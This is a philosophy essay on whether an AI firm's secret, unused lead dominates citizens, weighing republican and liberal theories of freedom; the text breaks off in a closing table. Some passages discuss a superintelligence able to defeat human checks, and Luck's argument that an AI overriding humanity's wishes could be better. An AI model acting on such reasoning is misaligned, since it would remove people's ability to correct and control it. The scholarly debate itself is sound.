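# Whether a firm's secret and unused AI lead already dominates citizens

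## The case and the terms it needs

In political philosophy, domination means being subject to another agent's unchecked power to interfere in one's choices. Republican theorists, named for the Roman republic rather than any modern party, hold that domination makes people unfree even if the agent never uses the power. Their usual examples of dominating agents are masters, husbands, kings and employers. A company that develops artificial intelligence (AI) and secretly holds systems far ahead of everyone else's is a newer and harder example. It could have a great deal of power over people who have never dealt with it and don't know that the power exists.

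### The firm

Suppose a firm has trained AI systems well beyond what any competitor, university or government can match, and runs them only inside the company. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (Stix, Pistillo and colleagues, 2025), a report from Apollo Research, calls this internal deployment, which it defines as making a system available exclusively to the organisation that developed it. The firm's leaders could use these systems to lock people out of the accounts they rely on for money, messages and work, or to feed a chosen group false information that its members would find very hard to detect. They mean no harm, have never done either of these things and have no plan to. Because no outsider knows how good the systems are, no court, regulator or rival is prepared to stop the leaders if they change their minds.

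The firm is invented and simpler than any real one. Stix and colleagues worry that real companies could accumulate power in this way, undetected and unconstrained. The case assumes the firm's lead, but we would need evidence to know how large a lead any real developer has.

The firm is ahead in AI, hides its lead, and does not use its power over people. These three facts are easy to confuse.

A firm's AI lead matters to citizens when it gives the firm the ability to interfere with them, and it matters more when the people who might resist lack equally good means of resisting. Being ahead is a comparison with other developers and doesn't by itself give the firm power over citizens. A firm could be ten years ahead of the world at playing Go and be no more able to interfere with a passer-by than an ordinary business is. Power over someone doesn't require a lead either, since a blackmailer can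 have it with a single photograph.

Secrecy is about who knows of a system, and doesn't depend on how capable it is, since a firm can hide a mediocre system or advertise a formidable one. Secrecy is also close to lying, which is a more ordinary wrong. If the leaders told a parliament drafting an AI law that their systems were no better than anyone else's, they would be deceiving its members about a choice they faced, and we can object to that without a theory of unused power. In this case, therefore, the leaders keep quiet and say nothing false.

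"Unused" here means that the firm has not used its ability to interfere with people outside it. Its engineers still run the AI systems all day to write code and plan experiments.

Changing one or two of these facts at a time gives four variants.

| Variant | Who knows of the lead | What the firm could do to people now | Who outside could stop it |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Only the firm | Interfere in their choices at will | No one |
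| B | Everyone; the firm has announced the systems but withholds them from others | Interfere in their choices at will | No one with authority to do so, though the public can protest |
| C | Only the firm | Nothing yet; the systems only speed up its research | No one |
| D | The firm and a regulator, but not the public | Interfere in their choices, unless the regulator steps in | The regulator |

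Variant A is the firm as described so far. Comparing it with B shows how much of the objection is to secrecy. If B troubles people just as much, they object to the power. In C the firm is ahead and says nothing, but it cannot yet do anything to anyone, so a person who objects to C as strongly as to A is objecting to what the firm may become. Citizens in D know as little as citizens in A, but a regulator can stop the firm. Whether that is enough depends on what kind of check a regulator provides when the people it protects do not know it is protecting them.

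### The terms

One everyday case can illustrate most of the terms. A warehouse clerk is deciding whether to speak in favour of a new road at a council meeting, speak against it, or stay silent. Her employer wants the road.

Philip Pettit, a leading theorist of modern republicanism, argues in *Domination and Subordination* (2026) that an agent interferes in a choice by removing an option, replacing it, misrepresenting it, or credibly threatening to do one of these things. The employer removes an option if he locks the clerk in the warehouse that evening. He replaces one if he docks her a week's pay for speaking against the road, because speaking and losing the pay is a different option for anyone who cares about the pay. He misrepresents her options if he falsely tells her that the council has called off the meeting. A snowstorm that keeps her at home does not interfere with her in this sense,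 because no agent caused it. A bonus that she is free to turn down does not interfere either, because Pettit counts it as an extra option rather than a replacement in *Republican Freedom in Choice, Person and Society* (2024).

Other theorists, such as Ian Carter and Matthew Kramer, use a narrower definition that counts only the removal of an option. The wider definition matters in the firm's case because advanced AI might mislead or manipulate people, which can leave every option physically in place.

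Now suppose that the employer does none of this. He knows he could fire the clerk for speaking out, but he is easy-going and lets his staff say what they like. She speaks against the road and keeps her job. Pettit uses an employer of nearly this kind to explain domination, which means being subject to another agent's power to interfere at will, or more or less at will, whether or not the agent uses it. The clerk chose as she wished, but only because her employer was willing to let her. Non-domination, the republican idea of freedom, is the absence of any such power over a person. Both come in degrees. An employer who would face a heavy fine and a furious workforce for firing her has less power over her than one who would face neither.

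Power is unchecked when its use depends only on its holder's will. If the law forbade firing the clerk for political speech and a tribunal would reinstate her, her employer's power would be checked, and his temperament would matter much less. Older writers called unchecked power "arbitrary", which sounds like a criticism, but Pettit insists that the republican definition is only descriptive. It concerns an arbitrary power of interference, which a kind person can hold, rather than a power of arbitrary interference, which suggests that the interference would be unjustified.

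Some writers use "domination" less neutrally. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Domination* (2018), most theorists agree that domination is a kind of unconstrained and unjust power. Under that definition, saying that the firm dominates people would already condemn it. Pettit's descriptive sense is more useful here because it separates the question of whether the firm dominates people from the question of whether that is unjust.

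Much unchecked power is trivial. The employer may be free to assign the good parking spaces on a whim, but nobody would call the clerk a servant for that reason. Republicans therefore give special weight to the basic liberties, which are the choices every citizen should be secure in making, such as speech, association, work and movement. A choice counts as a basic liberty only if everyone can make it at the same time, so taking whatever one wants does not count. The list also changes with a society's technology and culture. Pettit holds that unchecked power over any choice may be somewhat bad, but that it becomes clearly objectionable when it extends to the basic liberties.

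The rival idea is freedom as non-interference, best known from Berlin's *Two Concepts of Liberty* (1958). On this view, people are free "to the degree to which no human being interferes with" their activity, so the clerk with the easy-going employer is free to speak. Many liberals would add that interference should also be unlikely, which makes her less free if her employer often loses his temper. Berlin accepted that a liberal-minded despot could leave his subjects a large measure of this freedom, because it depends on how far control extends and not on who holds it.

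The harm principle is a rule about when power may be used over a person, not a definition of freedom. Mill argued in *On Liberty* (1859) that society may rightfully use power over someone against their will only "to prevent harm to others". Under this rule, the police may stop the employer from locking the clerk in, but they may not stop the clerk from spending her wages on gin because gin is bad for her. Breaking up the firm, or forcing it to open its doors, would mean using power over the people who own and run it, and they have so far harmed nobody, so the principle appears at first to favour the firm. But Mill also asks whether conduct is likely to produce evil for someone else, which leaves room for an argument about risk.

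Finally, republicans distinguish private domination (*dominium*), by individuals and companies, from public domination (*imperium*), by the state. The clerk's employer is an example of the first, and a city inspector who could close any café whose owner annoyed him would be an example of the second. The firm is private in all four variants, but variant D brings in the state, and an authority strong enough to protect citizens from the firm may be strong enough to dominate them itself. Pettit treats this as the persistent problem for any republican remedy.

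### Where the republican idea comes from

Roman law divided people into the free and the enslaved. The Romans called a slave's relation to a master, or *dominus*, *dominatio*. A free person, or *liber*, could make a standard range of choices under the law's protection, whatever anyone else wanted. A slave lacked that status however much latitude the master allowed, which is why the kindly master became the republican tradition's stock example. Machiavelli, the English republicans of the seventeenth century and many of the American founders wrote in this tradition, though the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Republicanism* notes that historians still disagree about who belongs to it and how to read them.

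The historian Quentin Skinner argues in *Liberty as Independence* that before the closing decades of the eighteenth century, English speakers widely agreed that to be free is not to be subject to arbitrary power, and that a different account then took hold. *What does it mean to be free*, Queen Mary University of London's introduction to the book, adds that, according to Skinner, opponents of the radical movements for democracy replaced the older account. The new account, that freedom is only the absence of restraint, suited them because it implies that a subject with no vote may be as free as a citizen with one. William Paley, who held this view, said that an absolute government might be "no less free than the purest democracy". Even if Skinner is right about their motives, those motives don't show that the new account is mistaken. Berlin, who was not hostile to democracy, reached a conclusion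 similar to Paley's about despots.

The revival began as an answer to Berlin, who had distinguished negative liberty (not being interfered with) from positive liberty (being one's own master). He warned that rulers had used the positive concept to justify coercing people for the sake of their "real" selves. Skinner proposed a third concept in *A Third Concept of Liberty* (2001), the British Academy's first Isaiah Berlin Lecture. Pettit, a philosopher, had already been working towards a similar idea. He and the criminologist John Braithwaite wrote of "dominion" in 1990, he tried "anti-power" in 1996, and in 1997 he settled on freedom as non-domination. This is still a negative concept, since it requires the absence of domination rather than self-mastery. Berlin had pictured freedom as a set of open doors. Pettit replies that the doors may all be open while a doorkeeper can still shut any of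 them at will.

### The question

Does the firm wrong citizens before it does anything to them? In variant A, citizens still have every option they had last year. If freedom is non-interference, the firm has not yet reduced their freedom, and any case against it has to rest on what it might do. If freedom is non-domination, citizens may already be less free without having noticed, because the firm may now have the power to decide whether those options stay open.

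Even if the firm dominates citizens, it does not follow that the firm has wronged them. Pettit distinguishes dominated people's complaint from any charge against whoever dominates them. A husband may hold power over his wife under a marriage law that he did not write and would gladly see repealed. Her complaint may properly be against the state, which could change the law and has not. Citizens in variant A might likewise have a complaint against a legislature that left AI developers unchecked, and none against the firm. The comparison is imperfect, because the husband got his power from the law, while the firm built its own and is the only party that can tell anyone about it.

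## The republican view: unused power over others already takes away their freedom

### Pettit's definition

Whether the leaders of the firm in variant A dominate anyone depends on exactly what domination requires. Pettit's best-known answer comes from his book *Republicanism* (1997), and Sparrow (2023), in *Friendly AI will still be our master*, later applied it to AI. One agent dominates another to the extent that it has:

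1. a capacity to interfere,
2. which it can use on an arbitrary basis,
3. in choices that the other could otherwise make.

The first clause requires a capacity to interfere, and Pettit now adds that the agent must know about it. Someone who has the means to interfere but doesn't know it cannot, strictly speaking, interfere. The firm's leaders know what their systems can do, so they meet this condition. The third clause allows domination to be partial. An employer may have power over the clerk's political speech but none over whom she marries.

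The middle clause is the difficult one, and Pettit has worded it in several ways. In 1996 he wrote of a capacity to interfere "with impunity and at will". In 1997 he called an act arbitrary if it depends only on the agent's own decision, so that nothing forces the agent to consider the interests and opinions of the people affected. This let him say that a tax collector interferes with taxpayers but need not dominate them, because a working democracy forces the tax system to serve their interests as they see them.

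The 1997 wording was hard to apply because anyone using it had to settle what people's interests were. By *On the People's Terms* (2012), Pettit preferred "uncontrolled", meaning "uncontrolled by the person on the receiving end" (quoted in Luck 2024, *Freedom, AI and God*). The test is now who controls the interference, whether or not it does the person good. Pettit gives the example of an alcoholic who may thank you for locking her drinks cupboard. If she asked you to lock it and you must return the key on demand, you interfere without dominating her. But you dominate her if you locked it uninvited and keep the key, even though her health benefits equally.

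The newer wording is also stricter in one respect. The people exposed to the power must have some share in controlling it, so restraint by someone else is not enough. This will matter for variant D, in which a regulator restrains the firm on behalf of citizens who know nothing about it.

### The kindly master

A Roman slave has a master who is fond of him. The slave has an afternoon off and could sleep, earn a few coins carrying baskets at the market, or visit a friend across the city. He decides to visit his friend, and nobody stops him.

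The master could have stopped him for any reason or none, and no court would have taken the slave's side. So the visit depended on the master's being willing to let him go, as well as on the slave's wanting to. The master gives permission even if he says nothing, because he knows he could say no and doesn't. The slave therefore always needs the master's permission to do as he likes.

Pettit rejects the idea that freedom is non-interference because it implies that a slave with a sufficiently kind owner is free, which he finds absurd. Goldwater (2020), in *Freedom and Actual Interference*, calls this the case of the lucky slave and explains the strategy behind it. Philosophers often judge a theory by how well it explains the clearest examples of its subject, and slavery is about as clear an example of unfreedom as there is.

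Republicans say the theory leaves out robustness. People need protection from interference both as things stand and as they would be if others changed their minds. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls this perhaps the central insight of the modern republican revival.

The example of the lucky slave may get some of its force from other features of slavery. A real slave could not leave his master, and people had captured him or held him from birth. Someone who judges the lucky slave unfree may be responding to this interference as well as to the master's unused power. The example of the easy-going employer avoids this problem because nobody captured the clerk, but fewer people will be certain that she is unfree. Republicans therefore benefit from an argument that doesn't rely on slavery.

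### The argument from ingratiation

Pettit starts from a point that Berlin himself made. If freedom meant only that nobody frustrates your wishes, a prisoner could become free by ceasing to want to leave his cell. Berlin thought this absurd and concluded that a closed door reduces a person's freedom even if they don't want to go through it.

Pettit applies the same argument to the wishes of the person who controls the door. Suppose that the clerk's employer dislikes her and would fire her for speaking against the road. Defenders of non-interference can agree that she is not free to speak. She then laughs at his jokes, praises his management and remembers his children's birthdays, until he is so fond of her that he would never think of punishing her. He still has the legal power to fire her. But if freedom requires only that he doesn't interfere and isn't inclined to, her flattery has made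 her free to speak.

Pettit finds this as absurd as the prisoner's escape. People flatter someone because he has power over them, and flattery helps them live with that power without reducing it. If the clerk flatters her employer in order to be left alone, she is still not free. The eighteenth-century writer Richard Price made a similar complaint about people whose choices depend on another's "indulgence" or "accidental mildness".

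A critic might reply that a theory of non-interference can explain what the clerk has lost, because she used to be able to ignore her employer's jokes and now can't both ignore them and speak safely. The republican can change the example so that the employer happens to like her from her first day. She then gives up nothing, yet she still depends on his liking her. But nobody grovels in this version, and the grovelling made the original conclusion seem absurd.

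This matters for variant A, because citizens can't flatter a firm whose power they have never heard of. If the argument works, it shows that the goodwill of the powerful is not enough to make anyone free, including these citizens. But the conclusion is persuasive because of behaviour, such as flattery, that these citizens don't engage in.

### Why only an outside check helps

The same reasoning applies to conscience. A master who believes it would be wrong to keep the slave at home is not acting on a whim, and he may never change his mind. But his conscience restrains him only while he acts on it, and the slave cannot make him do so. Republicans also have their own reason to deny that an inner restraint is enough. If it were, the conscientious master's slave would be free, and republicans would lose the example they started with.

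Republicans also deny that a low probability of interference is enough to make someone free. Suppose two clerks, Ana and Ruth, each have a one per cent chance of losing their jobs if they speak at the council meeting. Ana works for a gentle man who could fire her whenever he liked. Ruth works for a bully, but a tribunal would almost certainly make him take her back. A republican would say that Ruth is freer, because her low risk depends on a tribunal that would act for her whatever her employer wanted, while Ana's depends on her employer's temper.

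On Pettit's account, an outside check can remove a powerful agent's option to interfere, as when a bank's systems don't let any one employee freeze a customer's account. A check can also replace the option with a worse one, as when an employer can still fire a clerk but will have to pay a heavy fine. Or it can keep the agent from ever considering interference. The first two methods are also ways of interfering with other people's choices.

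The law does not have to supply every check. Pettit accepts that social norms, or the prospect of being slighted or ostracised, may be enough to keep richer people from using some of their powers. Such checks help less against the firm in variant A, since people can't threaten to shun its leaders over an ability they don't know about.

Ruth's protection is imperfect. Tribunals make mistakes and legislatures repeal laws, so she too depends on what other people choose to do. A republican has to explain why depending on a tribunal is different from depending on a larger number of kindly masters, and to do that must say which checks are enough.

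### The eyeball test

Since no check is perfect, republicans need a standard for how much protection is enough. Pettit's standard is the eyeball test. People have enough protection when they can look one another in the eye without good reason for the fear or deference that another person's power to interfere with them could cause. The test applies to the basic liberties and tolerates minor powers, so Ruth can look the bully in the eye even if he can still give her the worst locker. It also requires equality among citizens, and Pettit quotes Cicero on liberty: "if it isn't equal throughout, it isn't liberty at all".

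Despite its name, the test is about people's reasons to fear or defer to others, not how they feel or behave. A slave who defiantly stares his master down still fails it. Someone can pass even if she is timid and trembles before a neighbour who has no power over her. Deferring to a rich uncle in the hope of a present doesn't make her fail either, since she isn't deferring because he can interfere with her.

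Sparrow instead takes the test to reveal whether people feel dominated and, assuming that people usually have an accurate sense of their relationships, whether they are. The two readings will usually give the same answer in a warehouse or a marriage, but they give different answers in variant A. A citizen who met the firm's chief executive at a party would look him in the eye without unease. Sparrow would count that as evidence that he does not dominate her, while on Pettit's reading her ease is irrelevant, because he has a power over her that would give her good reason for caution if she learned of it. Whether people can be dominated without knowing it is disputed, but Pettit's version of the test at least allows for that possibility.

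### From masters to machines and companies

Sparrow applies the republican view to a machine rather than a company. He starts from a remark the computer scientist Marvin Minsky made in 1970 about a future in which computers had taken control, "If we're lucky, they might decide to keep us as pets." Many researchers who worry about superintelligence, meaning AI that greatly exceeds human ability in almost every field, have since tried to work out how to make it friendly. Sparrow argues that even a friendly superintelligence would leave us unfree, like pets with a kind owner, because it could still interfere in our choices without regard to our interests.

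Sparrow considers whether an AI could avoid dominating us by asking what we want and then carrying out our decisions, as a civil service does for a parliament. He argues that a government's power is compatible with its citizens' freedom only if they can check it when its reasons fail to convince them and, as a last resort, overthrow it. Researchers who worry about superintelligence generally assume that it could defeat any attempt to do either.

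Alternatively, engineers might build an AI that would never want to act against us. Sparrow admits that this pushes republican intuitions to their limits. He still thinks we would be living at the machine's mercy if it could harm us whenever it wanted to, and that only a machine that could not act against our interests would leave us free. He doubts that anyone could build one, or that something with such fixed desires would count as an agent. He concludes that if superintelligence is a real risk, we should reconsider whether to research AI at all.

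Luck replied to Sparrow in the same journal, *AI & Society*, accepting that a friendly superintelligence would dominate us but denying that this must be bad. Luck compares the superintelligence to a perfectly good and all-powerful God, who could also interfere in our choices as he saw fit, and whom we could not overthrow or meet as equals. If Sparrow's reasoning is sound, Luck argues, we should hope that God does not exist. But many people, including some who don't believe in God, hope that he does, and Luck thinks they must reject one of Sparrow's premises.

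Luck rejects the premise that we should want to be completely free. Luck imagines a future in which technology has made humanity rich, decadent and frightened, and humanity decides to destroy every alien civilisation that might threaten its comforts. An AI that could never act against our wishes would have to let this happen, while one that dominated us could prevent it. Luck thinks the future with the dominating AI is better all things considered. In a more familiar example, the philosopher Anca Gheaus argues that parents should have some unchecked power over their children, because removing all of it would deprive the children of the care and intimacy they need. Luck concludes that we should want as much freedom as is compatible with the right kind of agent stepping in for the right reasons.

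This is a serious objection to the claim that domination is always bad on balance, but it does little to defend the firm's power. Luck's example depends on a dominator that knows better than everyone else and interferes only when it is right to. Luck is not confident that even a friendly superintelligence would meet those conditions, and nobody has reason to believe that a company's executives would. The example also depends on all of humanity being about to do wrong, so that no human institution is left to prevent it. When a smaller group plans an atrocity, police and courts can stop it using powers that other people check.

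In Sparrow's and Luck's papers, a machine holds the power and may never use it. Other writers have applied republican ideas to companies, but mostly to companies whose systems are already being used on the public. Hamilton (2025), in *Digital Domination*, discusses social media and online advertising. In one example, a man shops for an engagement ring in a private browser window because he fears that advertisements for rings will appear on other devices and spoil the surprise. No one has interfered with him, but he has changed his behaviour to avoid what an advertising system might do. Hamilton concedes that the stakes are low, and Pettit might doubt that a basic liberty is involved.

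TikTok is a more serious example. American politicians feared that its Chinese owner at the time, ByteDance, could promote or bury content to harm the United States. Hamilton notes that some recent research has eased fears about the effects of social media algorithms, but he argues that the algorithms' potential influence still compromises people's freedom because users have no way to hold the companies to account. So he is partly writing about unused power, but over people who already use the product. He also observes that technology companies' speed and secrecy shield them from government oversight, which is closer to the situation of the firm in variant A.

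Hamilton describes both the algorithms and the companies as dominating people. The claim about algorithms is harder to defend. Jacob Sparks and Athmeya Jayaram, whose work he discusses, argue that algorithms have no wills and so cannot be dominating agents. Hamilton's argument is only slightly weaker if we attribute the power to the executives who decide how the algorithms work.

Maas (2025), in *Freedom in the Digital Age*, a dissertation at Delft University of Technology, attributes domination to the people who develop and deploy AI systems in areas such as healthcare and public administration. They make decisions that affect everyone else. The opacity of the systems makes it hard to hold them accountable, and wider social structures leave the people affected with little ability to challenge them. Maas points out that people can give up Facebook, though they lose something by doing so,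 but they can't live in a society and avoid the systems on which its basic institutions run. Citizens in variant A can't opt out either, since they never signed up for anything.

Maas also argues, in reply to the writer Shoshana Zuboff, that being exposed to uncontrolled power is itself the loss of freedom, whether or not the power is used. Zuboff treats the loss as a consequence of uncontrolled power. She has argued that technology companies, operating in a space without laws, went on to reduce people's freedom by collecting their data and steering their behaviour. If Maas is right, people become less free before a company first misuses its power.

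### The argument about the firm

The argument about variant A combines Sparrow's unused power with the human dominators in Maas's dissertation. Critics attack the premises marked with an asterisk.

1. The firm's leaders know that they can interfere in citizens' choices, including choices that belong to the basic liberties.*
2. Whether they interfere depends only on their own will.
3. An agent who can interfere in people's choices, and whose own will alone decides whether it does, dominates those people even if it never interferes.*
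4. So the leaders dominate citizens. (From 1, 2 and 3)
5. People are less free to the extent that another agent dominates them.*
6. So citizens are already less free, although nobody has interfered with them. (From 4 and 5)
7. It is bad for people to lose freedom in this way, even if nobody ever interferes with them.*
8. So citizens have grounds for complaint before the firm does anything to them. (From 6 and 7)

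The description of variant A makes premise 2 true. Locking people out of their bank accounts is a crime in most countries, but the law restrains the leaders only if someone could detect the crime and enforce the penalty. In variant A, nobody is prepared to do so. For a real company, premise 2 would need evidence.

Critics of premise 1 ask what "can" means, because the leaders would need the systems to work as planned and their engineers to cooperate. In a loose sense your neighbour can burn down your house tonight, but few people would call that a power over you. Whether the leaders' ability is more like the neighbour's or the master's depends on when a possibility counts as a power.

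Premise 3 faces the problem philosophers call "cheap domination". As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains, there are always some people who could gang up on you if they all chose to. If that were domination, everyone would suffer it all the time, and there would be little point in complaining. Pettit and the philosopher Christian List answer that a group dominates only if it is organised to act together, which a crowd of strangers is not. A firm is organised in this way, so it can still dominate on their account. Other critics of premise 3 deny that anyone can dominate people who don't know the power exists.

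A liberal can grant that the leaders dominate citizens, in Pettit's descriptive sense, and still reject premise 5. If citizens lose freedom only in proportion to the chance that the leaders will interfere with them, and the leaders are as harmless as variant A supposes, they may lose almost none.

Luck's objection is to premise 7. Someone who accepts the objection can agree with every earlier step and still hold that citizens have nothing to complain about if the right people hold the power. The citizens of variant A would then need to know what kind of people the leaders are, but they don't know there is anything to ask.

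## The liberal view: harm, interference and risk

Liberals can reject the republican argument and still object to the firm. Followers of Mill ask whether the firm is likely to harm anyone. Some philosophers of freedom measure how much freedom citizens lose from the chance that the firm's leaders will interfere with them. Others hold that exposing people to a serious risk can be wrong even if no harm results. A liberal could find the firm acceptable on one of these grounds and objectionable on another.

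### The harm principle

The leaders in variant A have harmed nobody, so Mill's harm principle gives no reason to punish them. Being better equipped than one's neighbours does not in itself harm them.

In *On Liberty*, Mill accepts that a government may take precautions against crimes before anyone commits them, as well as punish them afterwards. One of his examples is the sale of poison. If people used poison only for murder, the state could ban it, but they also buy it for innocent and useful purposes. Mill would therefore have sellers label it and record who bought it, how much and for what purpose. Honest buyers could still buy it, and a murderer would find it harder to escape detection.

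The firm's systems also have innocent uses, such as writing code and planning experiments. Mill's reasoning is therefore a better argument for requiring the firm to register its systems than for breaking it up. Registration alone would end variant A, because someone outside the firm would then know about the lead.

Mill also warned that governments can abuse the power to prevent crimes more easily than the power to punish them, since almost any freedom makes some crime easier. Restraining this particular firm therefore requires evidence that it is likely to do harm, and in variant A no outsider has any. A rule that every AI developer must report its most capable systems would not require such evidence, just as the poison register applies to every buyer, suspicious or not.

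Pettit once wrote that Mill was not concerned with power that its holder is unlikely to use. Beaumont (2019), in *Mill and Pettit on Freedom, Domination, and Freedom-as-Domination*, argues that this was a mistake. Mill wrote approvingly of patriots who tried to limit the power of kings, first by winning rights that a king must not infringe and later by requiring the community's consent for his more important acts. Pettit now accepts that *The Subjection of Women* (1869) deals with wives who lose their freedom through domination alone. So Mill cared about unused power, although his harm principle settles only when we may coerce its holder, not whether other people are worse off because he holds it.

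On Beaumont's reading, Mill and Pettit still disagree about how coercion would affect the leaders' freedom. Mill thought that stopping someone from dominating others does take away a freedom, though one that person had no right to. In a speech of 1870 he joked that somebody might accuse lovers of liberty of hypocrisy for not letting kings guillotine people at pleasure. He answered that he stood for "the equal liberty of all, and not the greatest possible liberty of one". A follower of Mill can therefore admit that opening up the firm would reduce its leaders' freedom and still defend doing so.

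### Measuring freedom by probability

Ian Carter and Matthew Kramer have developed an account of freedom on which unused power does matter, but only as much as it is likely to lead to interference. Kramer (2010), in *Freedom and the Rule of Law*, starts from the claim that a person is free to do something if and only if she is able to do it. She is unfree to do it if and only if:

1. she would be able to do it if other people did not prevent her, and
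2. other people's actions, or their dispositions to act, do prevent her, whether or not she tries.

Someone who can't run a mile in under three minutes is neither free nor unfree to run one, since nobody is stopping him.

Kramer's definition mentions dispositions, so interference can begin before anyone acts. If the clerk's employer has resolved to lock her in the warehouse rather than let her go to the council meeting, she is unfree to attend even if she never tries to go. The leaders in variant A have made no such resolution about anybody, so on this definition they don't make any citizen unfree to do any particular thing today.

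Carter and Kramer judge how free a person is overall by which options she can take together. Boccacci (2023), in *Domination and Freedom*, illustrates this with a highwayman who demands your money or your life. You can still keep either one, but not both. Domination typically removes many such combinations. A clerk with a vindictive employer, for example, can't both speak against the road and keep her job.

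They then weight these combinations by probability because, even if a person is clearly free to do something now, whether others will let her do it next year is uncertain. Roughly, an option that others have a 10 per cent chance of blocking counts for 90 per cent of one that is certain to stay open. This is the chance that they would block her *if she tried*. Without that condition, a clerk too frightened ever to speak would face no interference and would be counted as free as anyone else.

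Carter and Shnayderman (2018), in *The Impossibility of "Freedom as Independence"*, conclude that liberals can explain most of what republicans say about masters and tyrants. A clerk who flatters her employer to stay safe has lost combinations of options, such as withholding the flattery and staying safe. Someone whose master holds back only because he is in a good mood is more likely to suffer interference than someone with no master. On this view, domination usually reduces freedom, but through its effects.

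Kramer's account also covers constraints that people create unwittingly. He takes Pettit to count only constraints that people create on purpose, though Beaumont takes Pettit to include negligence too. If engineers at the firm lost control of a system and it shut down the banks, nobody would have meant to interfere with the banks' customers. Kramer could still include the chance of such an accident when measuring how much the firm reduces the customers' freedom.

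Goldwater thinks Carter and Kramer concede too much to republicans when they treat the lucky slave's unfreedom as a matter of probability. A prison wall interferes with a prisoner all day, not only when he pushes against it, and a law interferes even with people who obey it. Goldwater thinks slavery works the same way, so a slave whose master never interferes is impossible. If he is right, slavery is weaker evidence about the firm than republicans suppose. Walls and laws are already in place and would stop anyone who tried to get past them, but a citizen in variant A who tries to withdraw her money from the bank will succeed.

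### The gentle giant

Kramer imagines a powerful person who is unlikely to use her power, because probability would make no difference to the argument if powerful people were always fairly likely to use theirs. She is a giant, far stronger and cleverer than anyone else, who grows up in a village where she could force everyone to obey her. She loathes the idea of interfering with the villagers, so she moves to distant hills where she won't meet them. The chance that she will ever restrain anyone is effectively zero.

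Kramer thinks republicans have to say that the giant has severely curtailed the villagers' freedom, because she could still dominate them if she chose. He finds this a distorted description of people who never have to adjust to her wishes. He admits that such cases are rare, but adds that the power need not come from physical strength, and that someone with the talent or ancestry to attract loyal followers could be in the giant's position if she refused to let them follow her.

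Like the giant, the firm's leaders have no wish to interfere, but the giant has retired to the hills while they work every day to make their systems more capable. The giant is also a single person with a settled character, while a company can change hands. Carter and Shnayderman say that the slave of a kindly master is virtually as free as anyone else only if the master is extremely unlikely ever to interfere, to sell the slave or give him away, or to die without having arranged for the slave's release. They call this scenario "mind-bogglingly unrealistic".

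Similar conditions for the firm would be that its leaders will not misuse the systems, that no one worse will buy the company or replace those leaders, and that no one will steal the systems. The only stipulation in Variant A is that the present leaders mean no harm. A liberal who takes probability seriously would need to estimate how likely everything else is.

Gerald Gaus offers an example that is closer to variant A because it includes secrecy. During the 1990s, a former Soviet general in Ukraine secretly maintains a battery of nuclear missiles as a hobby. He never fires one and gives them all up at the end of the decade. Gaus says that the missiles would have made him less secure than he thought he was, but not less free, and that it would be odd to say his freedom increased when the general gave them up. By Carter and Kramer's measure, however, even a tiny chance of a launch would have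 made Gaus slightly less free, because death closes every option a person has.

*Freedom as non-domination, robustness, and distant threats*, which defends the republican view, accepts the conclusion Gaus finds absurd, that the general did threaten people's freedom, since only his lack of interest in war kept the missiles on the ground. The paper treats his case as a sign that institutions had failed, because nobody was monitoring the weapons. That worry seems sensible, but a liberal would share it. Unmonitored missiles are dangerous, and we can justify removing them without deciding whether they also make people unfree.

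Boccacci is a more sympathetic critic of Carter and Kramer, since he wants to keep their measure of freedom. He objects that, on their account, whether domination reduces freedom depends on the facts of each case. He borrows an example in which Tania stands in front of the only lift to Sue's flat. The country has no law, and Tania is strong enough to keep Sue out, but she always steps aside. If there is no chance that Tania will ever block her, Sue has the same amount of liberal freedom as she would if Tania weren't there.

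A dominating power might even increase liberal freedom. Boccacci mentions the old claim that Mussolini made the trains run on time, which would have let some Italians travel more easily. Similarly, if the firm's systems discovered a cheap medicine that let thousands of ill people return to work, the options those people gained might outweigh the small chance of interference. In that case, Carter and Kramer would have to say that the firm had made those people freer overall.

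Boccacci thinks it is wrong to say that a dictator may leave his subjects' freedom undamaged. He distinguishes how much freedom people have from how valuable that freedom is. Freedom can be valuable for its own sake and as a means to other things, including things a person doesn't yet know she will want. Boccacci argues that domination makes people's freedom less valuable even when it leaves the amount unchanged. This would let a liberal say that citizens in variant A have lost something without saying that they have fewer options. But it also gives republicans much of what they wanted, since on this view power can damage people's freedom without interference.

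### Pettit's reply about probability

In 2007, Robert Goodin and Frank Jackson defended a view like Carter and Kramer's. In an example that Goldwater quotes, they imagine wanting to paint their house white in a city that forbids it. They argue that the ban affects their freedom long before a constable comes to the door, so freedom must depend on more than actual interference. But they think it would be premature to worry about every remote chance that a constable might appear. They conclude that freedom is "the absence of any probable external impediments to action".

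Pettit replied in 2008 by distinguishing powers that people already have from powers that they might acquire. If someone already has an unchecked power over you, he argued, you are unfree however unlikely they are to use it. If they might acquire such a power, your freedom depends on how likely they are to acquire it. He holds that a kindly master's slave is unfree for the same reason that he takes the strict view of existing powers.

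Liberals have two answers. Carter and Shnayderman report the first, which is that a powerful person who is extremely unlikely to interfere is hardly ever found in real life. If we did find one, the people around him would have no cause for the constant fear that makes domination seem so bad, and so no cause to call themselves unfree. But the absence of fear can mislead, because citizens in Variant A would feel none even if the leaders were planning to lock them out of their accounts tomorrow. The liberal therefore needs to rely on the low probability of interference, not on how calm people are.

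Kramer gives the second answer. Nobody can ever rule out that some person or group will gain the means to dominate others, so we can only make this less probable. If Pettit considers probability when asking whether a power will come into existence, it is hard to see why he should ignore it when asking whether someone will use an existing power. Kramer adds that the two questions usually lead to the same policy, because the best way to keep people from using oppressive powers is normally to keep them from accumulating those powers.

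A republican can answer that an existing power puts the decision in one agent's hands, while the emergence of a new power depends on many people and a lot of luck. This distinction is reasonable for Gaus's general but works less well for an AI developer, whose leaders may be deciding every week whether to keep building the systems that would give them the power. If citizens' freedom depends on a decision the leaders can make at will, it isn't obvious why it should matter whether they are deciding to use a power or to finish building it.

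### Freedom as independence

Christian List and Laura Valentini have proposed a theory, freedom as independence, that falls between the liberal and republican ones. They agree with republicans that freedom must be robust, though only against fairly small changes in circumstances, such as a master losing his temper. But they reject the republican view that only unchecked interference reduces freedom. In their view, a fair law that a democracy has passed and can repeal still makes people unfree to do what it forbids, even if the law is entirely justified.

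On this view, an obstacle makes someone unfree if we can reasonably ask for a justification of it. Taxing people and locking up burglars therefore both restrict freedom, even though the state can justify them. Whether someone is free then doesn't depend on whether the obstacle is just, as critics think it does under republican definitions of unchecked power.

| Theory | Must non-interference be robust? | Which constraints count? |
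|---|---|---|
| Liberal freedom (Carter and Kramer) | No; possible interference counts in proportion to its probability | All of them |
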